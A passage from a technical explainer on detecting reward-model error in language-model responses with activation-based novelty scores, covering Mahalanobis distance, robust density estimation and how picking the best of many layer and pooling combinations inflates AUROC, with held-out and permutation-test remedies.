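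Engineers also have to choose how many directions to keep. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping between 32 and 256, but they found the directions and chose the number using the unfamiliar images, which engineers don't have in practice.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that robust density estimation combines dimension reduction with a covariance estimate that is less sensitive to outliers. It reduces dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear method that can follow curved patterns in the data. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, robust density estimation had a prediction rejection ratio between −0.22 and 0.16 across the length bands. A better covariance estimate may be necessary, but it isn't enough to make novelty a measure of reward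 error.

### The best of 96 scores

Testing 32 layers with three pooling rules gives 96 AUROCs, and the highest probably overestimates that detector's true AUROC. Suppose all 96 detectors are useless, with a true AUROC of 0.50, and the test uses 100 overrated and 100 sound responses. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the measurements are independent, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above 0.50, or about 0.60.

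The same thing happens with detectors that work:

| True AUROC of all 96 | Expected best score, 100 responses of each kind | Expected best score, 1,000 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the inflation. If the 96 scores behaved like ten independent ones, the expected best score in the second row would be 0.76 instead of 0.79. Trying more options increases the inflation. Adding four kinds of distance and five levels of shrinkage would turn the 96 combinations into 1,920, and the best useless detector would then score about 0.64 with 100 independent responses of each kind.

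The remedy is to measure the chosen combination again on responses that weren't used to choose it. This requires separate prompts for building the reference set, choosing the combination and testing it. Splitting by response isn't enough, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

If there is too little data for a separate test set, an engineer can shuffle the "overrated" labels among responses in the same length band and stage of optimisation, repeating the whole search after each shuffle. The best scores from 1,000 shuffled searches estimate how high a score selection alone can produce, given the real correlations between layers. If the real best score is 0.62 and 200 of the shuffled searches score at least as high, there is no convincing evidence from the search that any layer or pooling rule detects reward error.
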